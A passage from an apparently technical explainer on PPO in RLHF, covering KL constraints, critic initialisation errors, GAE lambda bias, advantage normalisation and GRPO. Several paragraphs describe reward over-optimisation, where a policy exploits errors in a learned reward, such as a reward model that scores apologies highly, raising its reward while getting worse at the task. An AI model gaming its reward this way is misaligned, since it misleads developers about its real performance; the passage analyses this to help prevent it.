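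*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) helps separate PPO's behaviour as an optimiser from the effects of its objective. With a KL penalty towards the reference policy, PPO kept the divergence between successive policies bounded. The KL budget in Su and colleagues' theorem requires roughly this, but for every update within a batch.

The experiments then replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which doesn't tie the policy to any reference. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model drifted steadily away and over-optimised the reward. Even a clip range of 0.0001, far below the usual 0.2, didn't prevent this.

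Limits on individual steps help PPO to optimise Ĵ reliably, but they don't limit how far it can exploit errors in r̂, because small steps in the same direction add up. Gao and colleagues observed that d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, grows in proportion to the number of steps. As a rough estimate, if each step has a KL divergence of 0.0001, it adds 0.01 to d. After 1,000 such steps, d is 10 and the KL divergence from the initial policy is 100.

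### The theorems' assumptions in practice

Many PPO runs meet the assumption of a fixed reward because developers freeze the reward model before training starts. The policy can then exploit the same error for the whole run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes using the policy's internal activations to adapt the reward model during training. This may make such errors harder to exploit, but it also means the objective is no longer fixed.

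The critic is often less accurate than the theory assumes, and this visibly harms training. Developers commonly start the critic from a copy of the reward model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a collapse in response length to this choice. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts values that are too low at the start of a response and rise as the response grows, which makes early tokens look better than they are.

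Suppose the critic's prediction rises by 1 over 500 tokens although the true expected score never changes. Each token then appears to add 0.002 to the expected score. With λ = 0.95, these errors add up to an advantage of about 0.04 for early tokens but only 0.002 for the last one. The policy learns to favour early tokens, and its responses get shorter. This is a serious problem for models that need long reasoning before they answer.

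The proposed solution is to train the critic on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions are accurate, and then start PPO. This lowers E₀, the critic's initial error in Su and colleagues' theorem.

*VAPO* (2025) identifies a related problem with λ = 0.95 in long responses. The final score has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in the advantage estimate for a token n steps earlier, which is 0.6% after 100 tokens and about 7 × 10⁻¹² after 500. Updates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Setting λ to 1 avoids the resulting bias.

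The critic's training target can also differ from the one in the theorem. Su and colleagues assume the critic fits the final scores that responses received. According to *Start Classifying* (2026), critics for language models typically fit targets that include their own later predictions. Su and colleagues note that such targets would add another error term to their bound.

A large model probably has no useful lower limit on its token probabilities. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but a token whose logit is 20 below the highest has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. The batch-reuse term in the bound contains 1/p_min², which would be at least 2 × 10¹⁷. PPO can still raise the learned reward when probabilities are this low, so assuming a lower limit is probably much stronger than necessary. Very low probabilities do cause problems when they affect good responses,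 as in Wolf and colleagues' runs that continued from an over-optimised policy.

Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages, rescaling each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Su and colleagues exclude this step from their analysis. Normalisation helps by limiting the size of the estimates, since no value in a batch of n can then exceed √(n − 1), but it also magnifies small differences. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.01 near the end of a run, normalisation multiplies both them and their noise by 100, so updates may not shrink as the policy approaches a stationary point.

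GRPO normalises rewards separately for each prompt, which can cancel a bonus. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO to train reasoning judges that compare two stories, and gave a bonus for correct verdicts that stayed the same when the stories were swapped. For any one prompt, the bonus either doubled the reward of every correct verdict or changed none of them. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the doubling, so the bonus had essentially no effect on training.

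Symmetric clipping is probably the least important of these assumptions. *Start Classifying* lists asymmetric clip limits as a common refinement in recent systems for training reasoning. The clipping term in the theorem depends on how often ratios leave the allowed interval, so a similar bound should hold with the narrower of the two limits in place of c.

These problems help explain why practitioners find PPO difficult. Zheng and colleagues describe it as unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters when applied to language models, partly because a policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference model have to work together. They identify policy constraints as the most important factor in making it work. Their stabilised version, PPO-max, could train for longer and on more data than ordinary PPO.

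### PPO on a learned reward in 2026

It is unclear how much of the leading laboratories' training still combines PPO with a learned reward. Researchers still use the combination, including in the 2026 studies of program repair and of judges' reasons described earlier. Other recent work changes the optimiser, the reward or both. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges with GRPO on verdicts a program could check, and their policies with an online form of DPO. *VAPO* keeps a critic but focuses on long reasoning tasks.

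GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the critic's errors but not those in the reward. If a program can check answers reliably, the error in the reward for correctness can be close to zero. But if developers also reward other behaviour, as they did for the search agent, the policy can again raise its reward while getting worse at the task.
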